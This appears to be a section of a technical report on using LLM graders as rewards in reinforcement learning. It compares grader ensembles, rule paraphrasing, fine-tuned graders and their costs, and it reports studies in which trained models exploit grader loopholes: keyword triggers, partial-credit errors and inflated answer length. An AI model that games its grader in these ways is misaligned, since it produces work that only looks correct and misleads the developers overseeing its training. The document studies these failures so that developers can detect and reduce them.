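Controlled experiments by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, show the danger of a consistent error most clearly. The researchers trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a correct checker to which they had added particular errors. Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models still did mostly correct arithmetic, but their accuracy levelled off early. When the keyword was "python", they learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly", 0.6% for "python"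 and 85.6% for a correct checker.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, because a keyword can be rare at first and then spread. This matters for a fixed wording because developers usually measure the grader's accuracy before training, when the model has not yet found the loophole.

Gupta and Joshi report that the model did not exploit a keyword that worked only half the time. This gives some support for varying the wording, because a loophole that exists in one wording out of five works only occasionally. It also suggests that varying the wording will fail for loopholes that exist in most wordings.

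### What existing training runs can tell us

No published training run appears to compare equivalent wordings of the same rules. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of grader and checker errors, report that nobody has yet studied errors in grading agents inside a training run. They mention one experiment in which training on negated rules lowered the model's score from 23.4 to 2.9. Changing a rule's meaning can therefore have a large effect on the trained model, but the experiment doesn't show the effect of changing only the wording.

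Plesner and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether to draw a wording for each group of attempts or for each attempt separately. They trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems with three tests each and reversed 10% of the test results. When they reversed the same test for every attempt in a group, the final score was 0.881, almost the same as the 0.884 without errors. When they reversed each result independently, it was 0.852. The gap was similar when they reversed all of an attempt's results together, with a score of 0.883 when this affected whole groups and 0.863 when it affected single attempts.

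This is because reversing every reward in a group also reverses every advantage. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the correct one, which still has the correct sign. Most of the settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But a second model, GLM4-9B, showed the same pattern, and the result is consistent with the argument for using one wording per group. However, the errors were redrawn each time, so the experiment provides little evidence about a wording that always makes the same mistakes.

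In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing test of a changing rule text. At each training step, they removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward, using the same selection for all 16 attempts at a prompt. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers on separate benchmarks every 20 steps.

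With the full set of criteria, the two graders' scores rose together at first, then diverged. On medical questions, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. Dropping half the criteria barely changed the peak but slowed the decline. Over steps 400 to 600, Claude's score on medical questions averaged 30.1% with half the criteria dropped and 28.2% with all of them. On science questions, the averages were 57.4% and 50.4%.

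The medical result is weak because nearly every setting had only one run, and runs can vary a lot. Two runs of the 4-billion-parameter model on medical criteria, with half of the criteria dropped, scored 26.2% and 23.1%. The run without dropout scored 23.2%, so the first run shows the reported 3-point gain but the second shows none. The seven-point gain on science is harder to attribute to chance.

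Another result from Yang and colleagues suggests that rotating paraphrases may not be enough to stop exploitation. Many criteria repeat a requirement in other words, and the team also tried dropping all such near-duplicates together. This beat dropping criteria independently in all six main comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the largest gain again depends on which run is counted. Their explanation is that a surviving near-duplicate keeps rewarding the same shortcut. Rotating paraphrases always leaves some version of the rule in the reward, so it may disrupt only shortcuts that depend on particular words.

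### Two graders in place of one

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did test ensembles inside training, but they varied the grader model and kept the wording fixed. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with GRPO. Each grader read the whole list of criteria and gave the response one overall rating. The table shows the trained models' scores on the English part of HealthBench, first with GPT-4o-mini as evaluator and then, where available, with GLM-5.3-Flash, which was not used in training.

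| Training grader | Evaluated by GPT-4o-mini | Evaluated by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 | – |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | 0.307 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean, disagreements dropped | 0.347 | 0.322 |
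| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted | 0.330 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted, disagreements dropped | 0.364 | 0.355 |

With the same criteria, the score ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending on which single grader was used. The plain mean of Gemini and DeepSeek gave 0.307, between the scores for each grader alone, so averaging the two was worse than using the better one.

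The researchers' method, RaRE, adds two steps. The first drops trajectories on which the graders' ratings differ by more than 30% of the scale. It replaces the reward for each such trajectory with the mean reward of the rest of the group, which makes the trajectory's advantage zero. Dropping about 5% of trajectories this way raised the score for Gemini and DeepSeek from 0.307 to 0.347.

The second step gives more weight to a confident grader. From the probabilities that grader $j$ assigns to the ratings 1 to 5, the method computes an expected rating $E_j$ and a variance $V_j$. The reward is

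$$r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1+V_j}$$

Suppose one grader gives the rating 4 a probability of 0.9 and the rating 5 a probability of 0.1, while the other gives 1 and 5 a probability of 0.5 each. Their expected ratings are 4.1 and 3, and their weights are 0.92 and 0.2. The reward is 0.78, compared with 0.71 for an unweighted average. On its own, this variant scored 0.330, slightly below either of its graders. Combined with dropping disagreements, it gave the best result, 0.364.

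That best result still led DeepSeek alone by more than two points under the outside evaluator. The simpler combination, Gemini and DeepSeek with disagreements dropped, fell to 0.322, below the 0.332 for DeepSeek alone.

Liu and colleagues call dropping disagreements the most important part of their method, but their own tests make this doubtful. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek served only to identify disagreements, dropping them raised the score only from 0.339 to 0.342. The results also vary oddly with the share dropped. On a subset of HealthBench, the Gemini and DeepSeek ensemble scored 0.314 with nothing dropped and 0.330 with 5% dropped, but only 0.273 with 2% dropped. Ignoring 2% of trajectories seems unlikely to do that much harm, so chance differences between training runs probably explain much of the variation. The HealthBench confidence intervals account for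 the choice of test prompts but not for these differences. On a science benchmark, where the researchers did train each model five times, the best ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single grader 0.406, which is not a significant difference.

Dropping cases where the graders disagree could also discard useful verdicts. In further runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the dropped cases. In one of them, the criterion required the response to state that doctors should not override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The response argued that overriding it could be justified, but GPT-4o-mini still rated it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. DeepSeek was right, but the response received no penalty because the case was dropped. For a rule against forbidden deletions, a developer might prefer to send such cases to a stronger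 grader. It may also help to subtract each grader's average rating first, so that a difference in overall leniency does not count as disagreement.

Training with most of the single graders also made the model write much longer answers. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the untrained model averaged 1,610 characters per response. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader raised this to 3,869, with DeepSeek to 4,260 and with gpt-oss-120b to 4,742. Adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini training reduced the average to 1,815 characters and raised the trained model's score on the subset from 0.296 to 0.314. If all the graders in an ensemble rate long answers too highly, averaging their ratings does not remove that bias.

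The RaRE results likely overstate how much paraphrase ensembles would help, because two models probably share fewer errors than two wordings given to one model. The results also suggest that a developer should compare any ensemble with its best single member, since a poor grader or wording can make the average worse.

### Exploiting errors that all wordings share

An ensemble averages out grading errors that depend on wording, but the model can still exploit errors shared across wordings. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how this exploitation grows. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as grader. Every 25 steps, they checked how much of the model's newly gained credit on the criteria three frontier models unanimously rejected.

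With GPT-4o-mini, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. This is the best evidence from training for a stronger grader, though it concerns accuracy rather than stability under rewording.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much wrong credit as gpt-oss-120b, but the two made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as if it had been stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. For example, a grader might take "go ahead and tidy up" as confirmation of a particular deletion. If different models make the same mistakes, giving one model several wordings of the rule probably won't remove them. A clause explicitly saying that a general instruction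 does not count as confirmation is more likely to work.

The time a model takes to find such an error varies. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment in which researchers can give a grader a known bias and see when the model starts to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments of this kind, models began exploiting six of eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A short pilot run could therefore end before the model starts to exploit a bias.

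The successful training run in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) is an example of how hard it is to tell what grader instability does to the trained model. Autorubric is an open-source toolkit that grades each criterion in a separate call. The researchers used it, with Gemini-3-Flash as the grader, to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 50 steps on instructions with about seven yes-or-no criteria each. The grader calls cost about $12. On 81 validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 and the responses became a third shorter, so the model had not simply learned to write more.

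However, 0.795 was the best score among ten checkpoints, and the researchers picked that checkpoint using the same prompts that produced the score. When they generated new responses and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain was 0.023 and could easily have been chance. The run shows that a fixed wording can train a model for 50 steps without obvious exploitation, but some models in the other experiments took longer than that to find a loophole.

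Fine-tuning the grader on known exploits can close some loopholes. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment in which the model learned that a grader would accept certain empty or meaningless answers, and 5 of 10 runs collapsed. Training the grader on examples of these answers prevented the collapses caused by these false passes. But a new search found other meaningless answers that the retrained grader accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

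A developer also needs to notice when the model is exploiting the grader. A reworded version of the training grader is a poor check because it shares most of the same errors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares medical models before and after training on written criteria. When evaluators saw the answers without the criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs, and an evaluator from the training grader's family preferred it by a smaller margin. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues with the weaker grader, the training reward kept rising to the end, even after scores from the frontier models had peaked. Periodic checks by a model from another family would have shown when to stop training.

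## What each approach costs, and how they combine

A training run that produces 200,000 trajectories and grades each on 12 clauses needs 2.4 million verdicts. Separate grading takes one call per verdict, or 2.4 million calls, and an ensemble of five wordings takes 12 million. Subasic and colleagues estimate that their gating classifier needs about two calls per verdict, or 4.8 million in total, although about three per verdict is more realistic for graded scores. Joint grading covers all 12 clauses in one call, so it takes 200,000 calls, or 1 million with five clause orders.

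### Calls are not tokens

The largest of these counts is 60 times the smallest, but the bills differ much less. Providers charge by the token (a word or part of a word), and an agent's trajectory is usually far longer than a clause. Separate grading sends the same trajectory 12 times, but prompt caching lets the provider process it once, store the result and charge less for reusing it. Caching works only when the prompts begin with identical text, so the saving depends on putting the trajectory before the clause.

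Suppose a trajectory has 20,000 tokens, a clause 100, and a verdict with a brief reason 50. Lail and Markham list GPT-5.4 mini at $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price, the whole run costs:

| Design | Calls | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint grading | 0.2 million | $3,720 | $3,720 |
| Joint grading, five clause orders | 1 million | $18,600 | $7,800 |
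| Separate grading | 2.4 million | $36,720 | $7,020 |
| Separate grading, gated ensemble | 4.8 million | $73,440 | $11,340 |
| Separate grading, five wordings | 12 million | $183,600 | $24,300 |

With caching, separate grading costs about twice as much as joint grading and slightly less than joint grading repeated in five orders. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that separate grading with GPT-5.6 Luna cost 1.82 times as much as joint grading with caching and 2.36 times as much without. They mostly used short texts, and caching matters much more on long trajectories, as the table shows. Some developers already pay for separate grading in training. *SIGMA* (2026), for example, computes its rewards with one call per criterion.

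Caching does not reduce the cost of output. If the grader writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the output alone costs $10,800 for separate grading and $54,000 for five wordings.

Repeating one wording is also cheaper than varying it, because some providers charge for the input only once when they return several completions of the same prompt. Here, five completions of one wording per clause would cost $9,180, while five different wordings would cost $24,300. The extra cost of roughly $15,000 is worth paying only if a pilot shows that wording has a real effect.

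### Cheap improvements to a prompted grader

Lail and Markham tested three techniques besides repeated sampling in their April 2026 study. They added a one-sentence criterion for the type of task, showed the grader an example it had already scored, and used a small model's uncertainty to decide when to call a larger one. Accuracy again means how often the best of four responses scored highest, and cost is relative to one GPT-5.4 call per response.

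| Grader | Technique | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | One call | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | One call, criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mean of eight | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mean of eight, criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mean of eight, scored example | 81.7% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 and mini | Extra large-model calls when uncertain | 74.9% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 and mini | Criterion, scored example and eight calls to each model | 82.6% | 6.8 |
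| GPT-5.4 mini | Mean of eight, criterion | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mean of eight, criterion | 85.8% | 1.3 |

Eight calls to a small model matched or beat eight calls to a large one at about a quarter of the cost, which is the most useful result for a training budget. The spread of the small model's scores predicted its mistakes only slightly better than chance, so this measure of uncertainty was a poor guide to when the larger model was needed.

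The gain from adding the criterion probably won't carry over to a rule-conditioned reward. The original prompt covered general qualities such as helpfulness and depth, so a sentence about safety or mathematics added new information. With a rule-conditioned reward, the clause in the prompt already provides that information. The study also used short texts with reasoning switched off, and it did not vary the wording of the criteria.

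### When a fine-tuned grader pays for itself

A fine-tuned grader costs money before it returns its first verdict. Let $L$ be the cost of labels, $T$ the cost of training, and $U$ the cost of retraining after each of $m$ rule revisions. If a verdict costs $c_p$ with the existing method and $c_f$ with the fine-tuned grader, the break-even number of verdicts is

$$N^* = \frac{L + T + mU}{c_p - c_f}$$

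In *How2Everything* (2026), grading 7,000 examples with GPT-5 cost about $15, or 0.21 cents each. At that rate, the 73,000 GPT-5 labels used to train a smaller grader would have cost about $156. On a human-labelled test set, the smaller grader agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of examples and with the human majority on 80.5%. The researchers then used it as a reward in reinforcement learning.

Suppose training costs another $300 and the new grader costs 0.02 cents per verdict. The grader then breaks even after 240,000 verdicts, a tenth of the run. If the developer also pays people $5 each for 2,000 labels, it breaks even only after 5.5 million verdicts, more than twice the run. Compared with a five-wording ensemble at 1.05 cents per verdict, the grader breaks even after about 1 million verdicts, including the cost of those labels.

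Frequent rule changes can cancel the saving from a fine-tuned grader. If the rules change every 400,000 verdicts and retraining costs $1,000 each time, retraining adds 0.25 cents per verdict. The grader saves 0.19 cents per verdict over a single prompted call, so it never breaks even. A grader trained to read any rule text avoids most of this cost, though the developer still has to test it on the new rules. The rest of the prompt should stay fixed, because changing it can make a fine-tuned model fail. *Augur* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model, not a grader, that succeeded on 8 of 11 cases with its usual prompt and on none with an unfamiliar one.

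A developer may not need to train anything. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which judge all the criteria in one request and return only probabilities, without text. The ordinary graders cost 16 to 357 times as much, but each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. At the Decider's listed price of $0.02 per million input tokens, joint grading of the example run would cost about $85.

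The Decider also returned identical probabilities when the researchers repeated its requests minutes later. But they did not reword the criteria or test long agent trajectories. Jev's developer warns that Jev may read scope and negation literally, so a clause with an "unless" would need careful testing.

### What a canonical form costs

Most of the cost of a canonical form is people's time. If an expert spends two hours translating each of the 12 clauses, a reviewer spends one hour checking each, and 200 calibration cases take five minutes apiece, the work takes about 53 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $5,300, not much less than the $7,020 for separate grading with caching.

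Using fewer calibration cases saves human scoring work, but the loss in grading quality can outweigh the saving. Calibrating RULERS on 50 human-scored texts instead of 200 lowered its agreement with human scores (weighted kappa) only slightly on essays, from 0.708 to 0.693, but much more on summaries, from 0.398 to 0.281.

The form can also make each call longer. Hong and colleagues report the average number of tokens per text, including input and output:

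| Material | One direct score | Plain checklist | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 1,421 | 1,255 | 4,812 |
| Summaries | 1,533 | 1,026 | 3,440 |
| Essays by English learners | 1,048 | 1,071 | 3,592 |
| Descriptions of data | 486 | 752 | 1,869 |

RULERS used two to four times as many tokens as direct scoring. A checklist alone need not increase token use, since CheckEval, an earlier method with a plain checklist, used fewer tokens than direct scoring on two of the four datasets. A few thousand extra tokens would matter much less on a 20,000-token trajectory.

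When a clause changes, someone has to translate and review it again and relabel the cases it affects. Old verdicts may also need replacing, which Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) call the "re-inference tax" in *Codifying the Judge*. Reinforcement learning avoids much of this because the model keeps producing new trajectories, which the grader judges under the new rules. The problem remains for stored verdicts, such as test results and labels for a fine-tuned grader. If the grader judges each clause separately, only the revised clause needs new verdicts, but if it judges them together, the revision may also affect its verdicts on the other 11.

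### Ensembling only the clauses that still flip

A developer can put the rules into canonical form, measure each clause's excess flip rate, and use several wordings only where that rate is clearly above zero. If 3 of the 12 clauses still flip, each trajectory needs one call for each of the 9 stable clauses and five for each of the other 3, or 24 calls. The total is 4.8 million calls, the same as with gating, but the developer doesn't have to train a classifier.

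Nobody appears to have tested this combination. The closest study is Han and Kim (2026), *Agreement Without Alignment*, which rewrote the contested clauses instead of ensembling them. Han and Kim split scoring guides into 75 criteria and had five graders apply them. An editor model then rewrote the criteria on which the graders disagreed most. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other criteria in the same way.

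On news summaries, rewriting the contested criteria raised agreement among the graders by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa, while the control edits had almost no effect. Agreement with human experts did not detectably change (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement met the standard for improvement that the researchers had set in advance.

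An editor can make graders agree by settling on one reading of a clause, but that reading may not be the intended one. If the editor decided that any general instruction counts as "confirmed", the graders would agree about the deleted logs and all be wrong. *SoK* (2026), a review of automated grading for legal answers, warns that a poor scoring guide can make every grade "consistent and wrong". The person responsible for the rule should therefore approve the new wording. Even then, the ensemble won't correct an error that the grader makes under every wording.

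A developer can use a small labelled sample to find out which extra calls are worth making. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) added a grader to a panel only if it reduced the error on held-out labels by more than a set amount. On one benchmark of response pairs, this gave 73.3% accuracy with about 3.5 calls, against 66.9% for a plain panel of seven. On two other datasets the method stopped after one grader, while on difficult mathematics the full panel remained more accurate. They mostly varied the model, but a developer could test additional wordings the same way and drop those that don't reduce the error.

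### Training a cheaper grader on the ensemble's verdicts

A developer can run the ensemble on only a sample of trajectories, then use the averaged verdicts to train a grader that takes less compute. Labelling 20,000 trajectories with five wordings takes 1.2 million calls, a tenth of the full ensemble's total. SARA needs less setup because it learns from the model's own single-clause grading, but it does not address the effect of wording.

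Huang and colleagues provide some evidence for this design, though with an ensemble of programs. Their system, PAJAMA, has a language model write short programs that score responses by different criteria, then combines the programs' votes. A reward model trained on the combined verdicts scored higher on the RewardBench benchmark than one trained on a proprietary model's labels, at a fiftieth of the API cost. The programs compared general response quality, so the result doesn't show that a grader can learn stability under rewording from an ensemble.

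The new grader copies the ensemble's shared error and may add mistakes of its own on unfamiliar trajectories. Because the model in training keeps changing, the developer needs to label new trajectories from time to time. Training several graders on the same verdicts and letting them vote would not help much. *Augur* proves that the gain from voting disappears as such graders copy their teacher more faithfully.

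### Sending disagreements to people

If two wordings disagree on 2% of the 2.4 million verdicts, people would have to review 48,000 cases. At three minutes each, that would take 2,400 hours, far too long for most training runs. Reviewing 1,000 of them would take 50 hours and be enough to find unclear clauses and collect labels, but not to supply the reward. For the remaining disagreements, the developer needs an automatic rule, such as using the mean or dropping the trajectory.

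People's time is best spent labeling cases where the grader lacks information, rather than cases where people disagree. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tried to separate these two sources of uncertainty on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. With the same number of new labels, choosing cases by how much information the grader was estimated to lack removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. But choosing the cases with the fewest existing labels did about as well.

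The grader's stated confidence was useless for this purpose. Lail asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict the rolls of weighted dice from descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the descriptions contained no useful information, and 15 when they were detailed and its predictions were almost perfect.

Reviewing only disagreements also misses the errors that graders share. Rao and Callison-Burch found that when Jev was most confidently wrong, ordinary graders gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to one of these graders cut the cost by more than half on most datasets, but never beat the best single grader by more than 2.7 points. To catch shared errors, people should also check a random sample of the verdicts on which the graders agree. They can check more verdicts in the kinds of case where the grader predicts human ratings poorly, as Kim (2026)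 recommends in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*.

### The costs side by side

Shared error can remain under every approach in the table, so the last column covers only instability.

| Approach | Up-front cost | Cost per verdict | Cost of revising a rule | Instability left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger prompted grader | Writing the rules and a pilot with human labels | One call to an expensive model | Edit the text and repeat the pilot | Repeat noise, and wording effects on untested rule texts |
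| Paraphrase ensemble | Writing and certifying rewrites | Five calls, or two to three with gating | Rewrite and certify the changed clause | Close cases, and some noise with few calls |
| Fine-tuned grader | Labels, training and tests on unseen rules | One cheap call | New tests, and often retraining | Rewordings unlike those in training |
| Canonical form | Expert translation, review and calibration labels | One call, with up to four times the tokens on short texts | Translate, review and recalibrate | Repeat noise, and differences between translations |
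| Canonical form, ensemble for unstable clauses | Both of the above, plus a flip test for each clause | Two calls on average if a quarter of clauses flip | Translate the clause, then repeat its flip test | Repeat noise on clauses with one call |
| Grader trained on ensemble verdicts | Rewrites, ensemble labels for a sample, and training | One cheap call | Relabel the sample, and often retrain | Unfamiliar wordings and trajectories |
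| Human review of disagreements | Instructions and trained reviewers | A few minutes of a person's time per reviewed case | Brief the reviewers and relabel affected cases | Disagreements that nobody reviews |
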